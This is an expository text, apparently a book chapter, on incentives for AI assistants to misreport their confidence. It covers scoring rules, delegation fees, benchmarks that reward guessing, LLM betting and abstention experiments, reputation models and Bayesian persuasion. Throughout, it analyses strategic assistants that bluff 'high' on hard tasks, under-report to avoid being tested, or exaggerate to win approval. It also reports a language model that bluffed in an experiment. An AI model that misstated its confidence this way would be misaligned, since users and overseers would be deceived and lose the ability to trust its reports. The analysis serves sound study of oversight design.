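This is the gap at p between the curve G and its tangent at r. For the quadratic score, G(p) = p², so the gap is (r − p)².

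### When the forecaster also wants the job

The proof of honesty assumes that the score is the assistant's only reason to care about its report. This assumption fails if the assistant also earns a fee when the user delegates. Suppose it receives 25 times the quadratic score plus a fee of 1 for each delegated task, and the user delegates whenever it reports at least 70%. An assistant with a 60% chance of success loses 25 × 0.1² = 0.25 in expected score by reporting 70%, but gains the fee. Every assistant with a chance of success between 50% and 70% also reports 70%, so the user again delegates tasks she would rather keep.

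Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study this conflict in a model where an AI agent reports its confidence and an overseer decides whether to let it act. They build on work by Boutilier, who had analysed experts with a stake in the decisions that their forecasts influence. In their model, the agent's payoff is

γq(r) − βD(p, r),

where q(r) is the probability that the overseer approves a report of r, γ is the value of approval to the agent, and β is the weight of the accuracy score. The overseer announces q in advance and wants to approve exactly those agents whose chance of success exceeds her break-even point. In the delegation example, γ is 1, β is 25 and the break-even point is 0.7.

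If the approval probability rises in a straight line with the report, the report loses little information. If the user delegated with probability equal to the report r, the assistant would report 2 percentage points too much (except near the top of the scale), and she could subtract them. But she would then delegate 42% of the tasks on which it has a 40% chance of success. The overseer's best rule approves every agent above the break-even point and none below it, so it isn't a straight line. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that under any such rule some agents do better by misreporting, even though the score was supposed to keep them honest.

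She can still sort the agents perfectly by setting the bar higher. The right bar is the "reserve report" r₀, at which exaggerating would cost an agent exactly at the break-even point as much as approval is worth to it:

D(break-even point, r₀) = γ/β.

Here (r₀ − 0.7)² = 1/25, so r₀ is 0.9. An assistant with a 65% chance of success would lose 1.56 by reporting 90%, more than the fee, so it reports 65%. An assistant with a 75% chance of success would lose 0.56, less than the fee, so it reports 90% and gets the task.

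| True chance of success | Report if the bar is 70% | Report if the bar is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 55% | 70% | 55% |
| 65% | 70% | 65% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% |
| 85% | 85% | 90% |
| 95% | 95% | 95% |

With the bar at 90%, the user delegates exactly the tasks above 70%. The reserve depends only on the score the agent faces, her break-even point and the ratio γ/β, so she needs to know which score is used but not how common easy and hard tasks are. For a break-even point of 0.4 and a ratio of 0.09, Lovén and Tarkoma calculate a reserve of 0.7 under the quadratic score and 0.622 under another proper score.

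The rule can move gradually from rejection to approval. In this example, the user could start delegating occasionally at 80% and raise the probability of delegating in a straight line to 1 at 90%. A gentler slope up to the same point would make some assistants just above the break-even point stop short of 90%. The resulting loss grows with the cube of the shortfall in slope, so it is small if the slope is only slightly too gentle.

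The same arrangement can be an equilibrium if the user decides only after seeing the report. No assistant reports a figure between 70% and 90%, so her response to an 80% report depends on her off-path belief about which assistant sent it. Under condition D1, she attributes the report to the assistant with the most to gain from it, which is one with exactly a 70% chance. She is indifferent about delegating to that assistant, so she can refuse.

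The method fails if approval is worth too much compared with accuracy. With a weight of 5 instead of 25, an assistant at the break-even point would lose only 0.45 even by reporting 100%, which is less than the fee of 1. The user could still deter every assistant below 70% by delegating only after reports of 100%, and then only 45% of the time, but she would do many tasks herself that she would prefer to delegate.

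Even where the sorting is perfect, a reported 90% can mean any chance between 70% and 90%. This matters to a doctor who reads the figure as a patient's risk, or an insurer who uses it to set a premium, but not to an overseer who only approves or rejects. Lovén and Tarkoma show that penalizing the agent by exactly γ for each approval would restore honest reports, though it wouldn't improve the overseer's decisions. They also note that the overseer has to know γ and β, which depend on how developers trained the agent, and that their model covers a single interaction.

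### Exaggeration that everyone expects

If a user adjusts her reliance in small steps, the assistant has a reason to exaggerate at every level of confidence. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies this case by adding a cost of lying to Crawford and Sobel's model. The cost might come from audits, the effort of falsifying evidence, or a dislike of lying. A quadratic score also imposes such a cost, because misreporting t as m reduces the expected score by (m − t)².

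Suppose again that the user wants her reliance a to equal the assistant's chance of success t, and that the assistant wants it to be higher by b. With a lying cost of intensity k, the assistant's payoff is

−(a − t − b)² − k(m − t)².

Where the displays separate types, the user works out t from m and sets a equal to t. An assistant that imitates a slightly higher type gains in proportion to b and loses in proportion to its existing exaggeration. These effects balance when

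(m − t) × dm/dt = b/k.

An assistant with no chance of success displays 0%. As t rises, the exaggeration grows quickly towards b/k and then stays close to it. With b = 0.1 and k = 1, the assistant displays 18% when its chance is 10%, 60% when it is 50%, and 90% when it is 80%. The user knows this pattern and converts 60% back to 50%, so she isn't deceived. But the assistant still has to exaggerate, because if it displayed its true 50%, she would take its chance to be 40%.

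Because the scale stops at 100%, every assistant in this example with a chance above about 86% displays 100%. Kartik shows that some types pool at the top however large the penalty for lying, though the pool shrinks as the penalty grows. At k = 10, the pool contains only chances above about 98%, and assistants below it exaggerate by at most 1 percentage point. With no penalty, the same bias would allow only two labels, one for chances below 30% and one for everything above. Penalties too weak to produce honest figures can still make a display much more informative.

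Kartik's examples include analysts at brokerage firms, who recommend a company's shares too strongly when their firm does business with it. Investors who know about the relationship can discount the advice. The equilibrium assumes that all receivers do this. A user who instead took an AI's confidence display at face value would rely too much on almost every answer.

*Costly miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021) models a platform that sends customers probability forecasts and faces a penalty that depends on the gap between each stated probability and how often the event happens after that forecast. The platform can avoid the penalty without revealing everything it knows, because it only has to be right on average across the cases that share a forecast. The paper's example is the property site Redfin, which described "hot homes" as having at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two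 weeks. Guo and Shmaya tracked 2,150 hot homes in Cook County, Illinois, in March 2018, and 53.1% had an accepted offer within that time.

When the penalty is high enough, the platform gets the same payoff as if it could bind itself to a forecasting rule in advance. That rule need not be the most informative one, so an assistant could display an accurate 70% for a mixture of easy and hard tasks and incur no penalty. When the penalty is low, the platform has to make its forecasts more extreme, and customers act on a favourable one only some of the time, both of which reduce what the platform could gain by cheating. In the platform's best equilibrium, its payoff never falls as the penalty rises, because a higher penalty makes its forecasts more credible. A company that sells an AI assistant could therefore benefit from accepting liability for misstated confidence.

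### Tests that reward guessing

Many of the tests that developers use to compare language models don't penalise confident errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this helps to explain why models state plausible falsehoods. A typical test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so developers who try to improve their models' scores will favour guessing. Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine used this grading and one gave partial credit for "I don't know".

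Kalai and colleagues attribute errors not only to scoring but also to the first stage of training, when models fit the patterns of a large body of text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong. Later training could teach it to decline those questions, but not if the tests keep rewarding guesses. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a shorter account of the research, likewise concludes that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

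Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right gains by answering if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0,

which simplifies to p > t. The penalty is 1 for a target of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. This is the fine from the delegation example in another form. There the assistant keeps its fee even when it fails, so its net loss on a failure is L − 1. With L = 1/(1 − t), that equals t/(1 − t).

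Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the target, because no single policy is best for every hidden penalty. An explicit target also lets evaluators check whether a model answers only when its chance of being right exceeds that target, even if the model never displays a percentage. They would add such targets to established tests, since a few specialised tests would not outweigh the many that reward guessing. Some school examinations have worked this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

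### Do models respond to announced stakes?

Researchers have tried describing stakes to models in the prompt. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, had three models predict whether six others would answer each of 100 math and logic questions correctly. In one condition, the predicting models said only "correct" or "incorrect". In the other, they also bet between 1 and 100,000 units of an imaginary currency at even odds, starting with a million units. Each condition had nine runs and 5,400 predictions, in four rounds with feedback after each.

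Accuracy was 81.5% with bets and 79.1% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.089). Betting models improved by 12.0 percentage points between the first and last rounds, compared with 2.9 for the others, though they also started lower. The size of the bet was more informative.

| Bet | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
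| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| Over 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

At even odds, a bettor maximises its expected winnings by betting the maximum on every prediction that is more likely right than wrong, so the odds alone don't reward it for matching its stake to its confidence. But the models couldn't bet more in a round than they had. With a million units and 150 predictions in the first round, a model could place only ten maximum bets, which gave it a reason to choose the predictions it was surest of. Part of the pattern in the table may also come from timing. The models' average holdings had grown to 4.3 million by the start of the last round, so they could bet more when their predictions had become more accurate. Todasco also didn't ask the models in the other condition for percentages, so the experiment can't show that bets reveal more than asking for their confidence directly would.

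Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for wrong answers in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*. Ten models could answer or abstain on questions from three tests. They gained 1 point for a right answer, lost λ points for a wrong one and scored 0 if they abstained. The prompt stated λ, which ranged from 0 to 100. A model that maximises its expected score should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for 10 and 99% for 100.

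Whatever the penalty, the models almost never abstained and their stated confidence hardly changed. The problem was worst on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. At penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67% on these questions, but made the choice consistent with its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer barely changed any model's behaviour.

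Wang and colleagues then applied the correct cut-off to the models' stated confidence after the fact, and all ten models scored higher. But the models were so overconfident that all ten still had negative average scores on that test, and would have done better by refusing every question. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may also differ from whatever internal estimate it uses when it decides to answer.

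In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) got models to abstain more often by offering a reward for it. The prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", so answering has the higher expected score only when the chance of being right is above 70%. The researchers also asked for a confidence figure and listed five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. When a model abstained, they asked for its best guess to find out whether it had held back a wrong answer or a right one.

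Without these instructions, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions in PopQA, a test that includes many obscure facts, and 53.3% of its answers were wrong. With them, it answered 56.4%, and 35.5% were wrong. It withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong, but also 19% of those that would have been right. Its accuracy improved to an average of 64.5%, which means that many of its answers still had less than the 70% chance of being right that the payoffs required. The instructions worked better than keeping the same number of answers with the highest stated confidence for two other models, but slightly worse for GPT-5 mini.

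The size of the penalty again made little difference. When Zong and colleagues raised the announced penalty from 1 to 100 in a separate test, GPT-5 mini abstained on 47% of the questions it would have got wrong, compared with 48% before. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 increased that share to 78%. Yet the model answered 68% of the questions it would have got right, although each answer could earn at most 1 point and abstaining earned 40. It seems to have responded to the larger reward by abstaining more often, without calculating when abstaining would score higher.

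These experiments imposed no real penalties, so their results don't refute the theory of penalties. A prompt can describe a loss of 100 points, but the model loses nothing when it is wrong. The experiments therefore test whether a model can act as if the payoffs were real, and models released up to early 2026 mostly didn't. A company that wants cautious answers from such a model can use separate software to withhold answers that fall below the confidence cut-off, provided that the confidence figures distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

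### Training with a scoring rule

Training can impose a penalty that a prompt only describes, because training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani and colleagues, 2025), which Wang and colleagues cite, concerns using more than a right-or-wrong reward to train language models to reason about their uncertainty. Zong and colleagues list three other training methods, ConfTuner, ADVICE and LACIE, that improve the calibration of stated confidence.

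A scoring rule needs care when the model chooses the answer as well as the confidence figure. Under the quadratic score alone, a model that is unsure of the right answer could give one it knows to be wrong, attach 0% to it and receive the maximum score. Adding 1 point for a right answer removes this temptation. The reward becomes

x − (r − x)²,

and an honest model with probability p of being right expects p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model does best to give the answer most likely to be right and then state its confidence honestly.

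The same correction doesn't work with the logarithmic score. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0, while an honest attempt would have a negative expected reward unless its chance of being right was above about 65%. The score has to be proper, and its heaviest penalties must not be so large that a deliberately wrong answer has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt.

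Developers usually reward other things too, such as approval from human raters or permission to act without supervision. If either depends on the displayed confidence, the conflict that Lovén and Tarkoma describe returns during training, and the model can learn to exaggerate despite the proper score. Giving accuracy more weight relative to approval reduces the exaggeration. Under a quadratic score, quadrupling that weight halves the distance between the overseer's break-even point and the reserve report.

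## Reputation when the same assistant is used repeatedly

A company that sells an AI assistant usually wants its customers to come back, so the prospect of losing one can work like a fine. In the delegation example, a fine for failures after a "high" display stops the assistant from bluffing on hard tasks if it is at least 1.67 times the fee. Suppose there is no fine, but the user stops using the assistant the first time a task fails after "high". A bluff on a hard task earns the fee but carries a 60% risk of losing all later business, so bluffing loses money on average if that business is worth more than 1.67 times the fee.

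Reputation can deter an assistant from bluffing only if the user is unsure what kind of assistant she has. A contract can impose a fine whatever anyone believes, but a user will drop an assistant after a failure only if the failure gives her a reason to. If she is certain that it displays its confidence honestly, she will attribute the failure to bad luck, since one easy task in ten goes wrong anyway. If she is certain that it cares only about fees, she will expect it to bluff on the last task she brings. It then has no reputation to protect on the task before that, so she will expect it to bluff there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier task.

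Economists first analysed reputation in the case of threats. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) re-examined Reinhard Selten's chain-store game, in which a firm faces a series of possible competitors and might fight the early ones to scare off the rest. If everyone knows the firm's payoffs and the number of rounds, backward reasoning rules this out, but a little doubt about the payoffs is enough to make a tough reputation worth building. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) applied the idea to advice from someone whose motives are uncertain. An adviser becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information, which can make a long relationship work without a binding contract. In some situations, however, the adviser gains more by exploiting that credibility. For an assistant, one such situation might be a single task with an unusually large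 fee.

### Experts who want to look able

Users care about ability as well as motives, and wanting to look able can distort an adviser's advice even when the adviser has no stake in what the user does. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, studied an expert who receives a private signal about some fact and reports on it. Better experts receive more accurate signals. An evaluator later learns the truth, compares it with the report and revises her opinion of the expert's ability. The expert cares only about that opinion.

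The simplest case has two possible facts and two possible signals. Suppose an assistant has to say whether a program contains a bug, and its signal is right 75% of the time on average. If the user believes its reports, being right raises her opinion of it and being wrong lowers it, so it gives whichever answer is more likely to prove right. When half of all programs have bugs, this is always the answer its signal favors, so it reports honestly. When only 10% have bugs, a signal of a bug raises the probability to just 25%, so the assistant does better by saying "no bug" every time. The user then learns nothing, even though she might want to know whether the chance of a bug is 25% or 4%. Honest reports are possible only if the share of programs with bugs is between 25% and 75%.

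Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that when signals vary continuously, full honesty is impossible except in special cases, such as when nobody has any prior information about the answer. In their main examples, the expert shades her report towards what the evaluator already expects, because an extreme prediction suggests a poor signal. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999), an earlier draft of a companion article, found that even the most informative equilibrium has at most two messages, so the expert can credibly convey the direction of her information but not its strength. That would be a serious limitation for a confidence display, which is meant to convey strength.

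Experts who know how able they are may instead be tempted to exaggerate. The better ones tend to hold more extreme beliefs, so the temptation arises when the evaluator expects each expert to report her own final estimate. Competition doesn't necessarily help. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that if several experts have independent information and care about their expected relative standing, each has the same incentives as she would alone.

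### The Confidence Game

The evaluator in that model always learns the truth eventually, but a user who does a task herself never finds out whether the assistant would have failed. Arghal and colleagues built this into the Confidence Game, a two-round game in which the user also doubts both the assistant's honesty and its ability.

1. Before the first round, chance makes the assistant honest or strategic and, independently, able or less able. These traits stay fixed, and only the assistant knows them.
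2. In each round, the user brings a task. It is easy with a higher probability if the assistant is able. The assistant sees whether the task is easy or hard and displays "high" or "low".
3. The user delegates the task or does it herself. If she delegates, she pays the fee and sees whether the assistant succeeds. Otherwise she learns nothing more about it.
4. She revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes them into the second round.

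An honest assistant always displays the truth. A strategic one maximises δ times its first fee plus 1 − δ times its second. The second round can stand for all later business. The weight of the current fee relative to the future is κ = δ/(1 − δ), so a patient assistant has a low κ.

This example keeps the payoffs of the delegation example and its success rates of 90% on easy tasks and 40% on hard ones. The user's threshold for relying on the assistant is therefore still a 70% chance of success, which corresponds to a probability of 0.6 that the task is easy. Suppose that able and less able assistants are equally common, and that 70% of tasks are easy for an able assistant and 30% for a less able one. Half of all tasks are then easy, as before. The remaining parameter is h, the share of assistants that are honest.

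### The last round

In the second round, a strategic assistant has no reputation left to protect. If the user delegates after "high" and not after "low", it displays "high" on every task. High displays then come from all the easy tasks and from the hard tasks of strategic assistants, so the probability that a task marked "high" is easy is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − h)) = 1 / (2 − h).

This reaches 0.6 when h is 1/3, so a user who enters the round with her original beliefs trusts a high display only if at least a third of assistants are honest. If half are honest, a task marked "high" succeeds 73% of the time, and she averages 6.25 per task, compared with 6 without an assistant and 7 if every assistant were honest.

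Arghal and colleagues call this region "conditional trust" and the region below it "distrust", where she does everything herself. Exactly on the boundary she is indifferent, which matters in the first round. The region of conditional trust can also include "blind trust", where she delegates whatever the display shows. Blind trust requires tasks to be easy often enough that she would delegate without any display, which they aren't here. It also requires honest assistants not to be too common, because otherwise "low" would be a reliable warning and she would act on it.

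### Why honesty fails in the first round

Arghal and colleagues proved that patience does not make a strategic assistant honest in the first round, even though it has future fees to lose. Suppose every assistant reported honestly. Every task marked "high" would be easy, and honest and strategic assistants would fail on such tasks equally often. A failure would therefore give the user no evidence about honesty or ability. A strategic assistant could then mark a hard task "high", collect the fee and pass off a failure as bad luck.

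Admitting that a task is hard would harm the assistant's reputation, because less able assistants face more hard tasks. If half of assistants are honest, then after an honest "low" the user expects only 42% of the assistant's tasks to be easy, instead of 50%. In the second round, a task marked "high" would then have a 69.6% chance of success, compared with 76.7% after an honest "high". Since 69.6% is just below her threshold, she would refuse to delegate the task. The assistant that admits to a hard task would therefore lose both the current fee and the next one.

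### When strategic assistants always bluff, and when they sometimes do

If strategic assistants instead bluff on every hard task, a failure becomes evidence that the assistant is strategic. The larger the share of honest assistants, the more readily the user attributes a failure to bad luck. If half of assistants are honest, a single failure after "high" lowers her belief that the assistant is honest from 50% to 12.5%. She then expects only a 64% chance of success even if it displays "high" in the second round, so she stops delegating. She would keep delegating after a failure only if at least about 83% of assistants were honest.

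Above 0.83, in what Arghal and colleagues call the robust region, a failure costs a strategic assistant nothing, so it bluffs on every hard task, however patient it is. Between 1/3 and 0.83 lies the fragile region, where trust survives a success but not a failure. (For other parameters there is also an "exposed" region, where universal bluffing destroys trust even if the task succeeds, but it is empty here.)

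In the fragile region, whether strategic assistants bluff on hard tasks depends on their patience. In units of the second fee, keeping the user's trust is worth 1. A bluff earns κ now and has a 40% chance of keeping her trust. An honest "low" earns nothing now but keeps her trust, because only honest assistants display "low" when all strategic assistants bluff. Strategic assistants therefore bluff on every hard task if κ + 0.4 exceeds 1, that is, if κ is above 0.6. This restates the condition from the start of the section, since κ below 0.6 means that the future is worth more than 1.67 times the current fee.

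A patient strategic assistant can't always bluff, because failures would then cost it too much, and it can't always be honest, because failures would then cost it nothing. It bluffs just often enough that one failure leaves the user exactly indifferent about trusting it again. For a share h of honest assistants, this rate is

x = (1/6) × (0.29/(1 − h) − 0.315) / 0.225.

The fraction 1/6 is the failure rate on easy tasks divided by the failure rate on hard tasks, and the other figures come from the distribution of abilities. When the share is one half, x is 0.196, so strategic assistants bluff on about 20% of hard tasks.

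Patience doesn't appear in this formula and affects only how often the user forgives a failure. After a failure, she is indifferent between delegating and not delegating, so she can delegate with any probability. In equilibrium, she trusts the assistant again with probability 1 − κ/0.6, which makes it indifferent between bluffing and honesty on a hard task. She forgives half of all failures if κ is 0.3 and five in six if κ is 0.1, but the assistant bluffs at the same rate in both cases.

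| Share of honest assistants | Bluffing rate if patient | User's average payoff in the first round if strategic assistants are patient | Her payoff if they are impatient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 38% | 6.66 | 6.10 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 6.85 | 6.25 |
| 0.6 | 30% | 6.82 | 6.40 |
| 0.7 | 48% | 6.78 | 6.55 |
| 0.8 | 84% | 6.75 | 6.70 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 6.85 | 6.85 |

When the share of honest assistants is 0.5, concern for reputation gives the user most of the payoff that fully honest displays would. This effect weakens as honest assistants become more common, because strategic ones can more easily pass as honest. As the share rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the user's first-round payoff falls because the extra bluffing slightly outweighs the benefit of meeting fewer strategic assistants.

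The first row follows a different rule. At a share of 0.4, the formula would give a bluffing rate of 12%. But if strategic assistants bluffed so rarely, a "low" display would be weak evidence of honesty and would still suggest low ability, so the user would distrust any assistant that sent it. Strategic assistants therefore bluff more, which makes "low" better evidence of honesty, until the user is just willing to trust an assistant that has displayed it. This rule applies when the share is below about 0.47. The bluffing rate reaches its minimum of 17% at about that share.

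Patient assistants can gain trust that they would not get in a single round. At a share of 0.3, the user would refuse every task in a one-round game. With a second round to come, there is an equilibrium in which patient strategic assistants bluff on 60% of hard tasks, which leaves high displays accurate enough for her to delegate.

### Displaying "low" on an easy task

An assistant that expects to fail has a reason to avoid being hired, because a task it never attempts can't damage its reputation. If users delegated after seeing "low" confidence but not after seeing "high", a strategic assistant might display "high" on hard tasks to keep users away and "low" on easy tasks to attract them.

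For a user to read displays backwards like this, "high" must be at least as common on hard tasks as on easy ones. Let a strategic assistant display "high" with probability σ⁺ on easy tasks and σ⁻ on hard ones. Since honest assistants display "high" on all their easy tasks and none of their hard ones, the condition is

(1 − h)σ⁻ ≥ h + (1 − h)σ⁺.

The left-hand side can't exceed 1 − h and the right-hand side can't be below h, so h can be at most one half. Arghal and colleagues proved that under-reporting that affects the assistant's payoff occurs only when the user believes honest assistants are a minority. Changing the fee or the value of the task doesn't alter that limit.

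In one of their examples, 15% of assistants are honest and 86% of tasks are easy. Strategic assistants display "low" on every easy task and "high" on about 30% of hard ones. The user refuses every task marked "high" and delegates five in six of those marked "low". A strategic assistant can thus avoid a test it would probably fail by displaying "high", and the user still trusts it in the next round.

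A minority of honest assistants is necessary for this but not sufficient. With the delegation example's figures, no share of honest assistants produces such an equilibrium. At least 60% of the tasks marked "low" would have to be easy, which requires strategic assistants to mark many of their hard tasks "high". But "high" would then suggest such low ability and honesty that an assistant couldn't use it to protect its reputation.

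### What the results assume

The last round can have several equilibria for the same beliefs. Suppose again that half of assistants are honest, and the strategic ones report backwards, displaying "low" on easy tasks and "high" on hard ones. The display then carries no information, and the user does everything herself. Strategic assistants earn nothing whatever they display, so they have no reason to change. Restrictions on off-path beliefs don't rule out this equilibrium, because honest assistants use both displays.

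Arghal and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that play in the last round is weakly Pareto efficient, meaning that no other equilibrium for the same beliefs makes both sides strictly better off. This assumption rules out the backwards equilibrium, because conditional trust would give the user 6.25 instead of 6 and a strategic assistant 1 instead of 0. Without it, a user might refuse everything later after an early "high" but trust the assistant after an early "low". The later loss could exactly cancel the gain from the current fee, leaving a strategic assistant indifferent between the displays and therefore willing to be honest. Honesty fails in the last round with or without the assumption.

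The user in the model is myopic. She carries her beliefs forward but chooses whatever is best in the current round, so she never delegates a task just to see how the assistant does. A user who looked ahead would sometimes delegate a doubtful task to gain evidence, and assistants would find it harder to avoid being tested. The same analysis applies to a stream of different users who share a public record of displays and outcomes. Arghal and colleagues also assume that able and less able strategic assistants follow the same reporting rule, and that the user's choices depend on her current beliefs and not on how she formed them. When they put a language model in the strategic assistant's place, it bluffed on many hard tasks, but it did not always bluff where the theory predicts constant bluffing.

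### When concern for reputation destroys information

The honest assistants in the Confidence Game tell the truth regardless of the consequences for themselves, but an adviser who shares the user's interests might not. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) studied an adviser who wants the decision maker to choose well both now and later, and who therefore wants him to keep listening. In one of his examples, an investor consults a financial adviser about a risky asset. A good adviser wants what the investor wants, while a biased one wants to sell her own stock and always wants him to buy more. The investor later learns how the asset performed.

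Suppose half of advisers are good and half are biased. Good advisers have information that is right 75% of the time, and biased advisers always say "buy". When a good adviser honestly says "buy" and turns out to be right, the investor's belief that she is good falls from 50% to 43%. If she is wrong, it falls to 20%. Saying "don't buy" proves that she is good, even if the asset does well. She is therefore tempted to say "don't buy" against her own information, so that the investor will follow her advice next time.

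That temptation grows as more good advisers give in to it. The more often they say "don't buy" regardless of what they know, the less the investor infers from it about the asset, so a false "don't buy" does less harm to his current decision. At the same time, "buy" becomes a stronger sign of bias. Morris proved that if the second decision is important enough relative to the first, the adviser conveys no information in the first round. In a standard costly signalling game, a good type with more to gain from standing out is more likely to do so. Here the harm from a false message depends on whether the investor believes it, and falls to zero as he stops listening.

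Honest assistants in the Confidence Game have the same incentive but don't act on it. Suppose half of all assistants are honest and strategic assistants bluff on every hard task. When an assistant displays "high" and succeeds, the user's belief that it is honest falls from 50% to 41%. A "low" display would have raised that belief to 100%. Which model suits an AI assistant depends on its training. An assistant trained to display accurate confidence whatever the consequences would resemble Arghal and colleagues' honest type, but one trained to be useful over a long relationship might learn to hedge on easy tasks to avoid looking like a bluffer.

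Morris's result has limits. In Sobel's model, the bad adviser wants the opposite of what the decision maker wants, rather than always pushing in one direction, so telling the truth never makes a good adviser look bad. Honesty can also survive if advisers have perfect information or can prove afterwards what they knew, provided they care enough about the future. An adviser who values truth for its own sake is more likely to stand out from a biased one. In *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, Chen and Ishida (2015) found that concern for reputation can lead unbiased experts to take the suspect position deliberately.

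Reputation can still benefit the user. Morris distinguishes a discipline effect, in which bad advisers behave better, from a sorting effect, in which the decision maker learns whom to trust, and weighs both against the information that good advisers suppress. The delegation example shows the first two effects at a share of one half. When strategic assistants are impatient and always bluff, the user averages 6.25 in the first round and 6.36 in the second, because the first round helps her decide whom to trust. When they are patient, she averages 6.85 and then 6.25. Their better behaviour in the first round gives her less useful evidence about who is honest, but she gains more from discipline than she loses from weaker sorting.

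Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, constructed a case in which concern for reputation destroys the whole value of a market. A motorist can't tell whether her car needs a new engine or only a tune-up. A bad mechanic always replaces the engine, so a good mechanic who replaces one risks looking bad, even when the car needs it. To protect his reputation, he performs tune-ups on cars that need new engines. Motorists foresee this and stop hiring him, even though he wants to repair their cars properly.

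Ely, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine later identified two conditions behind this result in *When is Reputation Bad?*. Customers must be free not to hire the expert, and anything that would make them want to hire him must risk making him look bad. Confidence displays can meet both conditions, because the user can always do the task herself and the "high" display that persuades her to delegate is also the one bluffers use. In the Confidence Game, the market survives because honest assistants display "high" on easy tasks regardless of the risk.

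A user who stops delegating also stops seeing outcomes, so a distrusted assistant has no chance to regain trust. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* examines whether forgetting would help in the mechanic's case. If motorists observe a long but limited stretch of the past, bad signs lead some of them not to hire him, later motorists see those refusals and don't hire him either, and the problem persists. If they observe only a short stretch, they never learn enough to change their decisions, so the mechanic has no reason to distort his work, but his reputation doesn't help them decide whether to hire him.

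Longer horizons for customers are more promising, because Ely and Välimäki showed that the losses can be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives. A company that uses one assistant for thousands of tasks has such objectives, and it could benefit from delegating some doubtful tasks just to learn from the results. But the prospect of future business is not always as effective as a binding promise. In *Persuasion for the Long-Run*, Best and Quigley (2016) studied a long-lived sender who faces a succession of short-lived receivers, where noisy evidence about what the sender knew emerges after each round. Such a sender can earn as much from future credibility as from committing to a reporting rule in advance only if the best rule to commit to is an honest one.

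## Display rules fixed in advance by a designer

So far, the assistant has chosen each display after seeing the task, so it could always switch to "high" on a hard task. A company can instead choose the rule before any task arrives, for example with software that converts the model's internal score into a label. If the company can't depart from that rule later, it has what economists call commitment. It then compares whole rules, taking into account how users will respond to each, and the fee from a single bluff no longer matters.

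*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out which rule such a designer would choose. In its main example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but he must by law report the results in full. The judge acquits everyone if he investigates nothing, and convicts 30% if his investigation always reveals the truth.

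The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, it points to guilt for those 30 and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge convicts all 60, because each is as likely to be guilty as not. Although she knows how he designed the investigation and reasons correctly about it, she makes as many mistakes as she would by acquitting everyone, because she convicts 30 innocent people instead of letting 30 guilty people go.

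### The rule that maximises delegation

Bayes' rule restricts the designer in only one way: the receiver's beliefs after the various messages, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to her prior. For the judge, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that some rule produces any set of beliefs with the right average. If a message is to occur with probability τ and leave the receiver with belief μ(t) in type t, the designer sends it for type t with probability

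μ(t) × τ / p(t).

In the delegation example, the user starts with a belief of 0.5 that a task is easy and delegates if her belief reaches 0.6. A company that wants as much delegation as possible should therefore leave her belief at exactly 0.6 as often as it can, and at 0 the rest of the time. If τ is the share of tasks marked "high", 0.6τ must equal 0.5, so τ is 5/6. Under the formula, the assistant then displays "high" on every easy task and on 0.4 × (5/6) / 0.5 = two thirds of hard ones.

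The same answer comes from a graph of the company's payoff against the user's belief. The payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.6 and 1 from there on. Kamenica and Gentzkow draw the lowest concave curve that never falls below this graph. Here the curve rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.6, then stays flat. Its height at the prior is the highest expected payoff the company can get, which is 5/6 when the prior is 0.5.

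The calculation assumes that the user delegates after "high", although she is indifferent. The company could give her a definite reason to delegate with little loss of delegation overall. If it marked 61% of hard tasks "high" instead of 67%, those displays would be right 71% of the time and she would still delegate 81% of her tasks.

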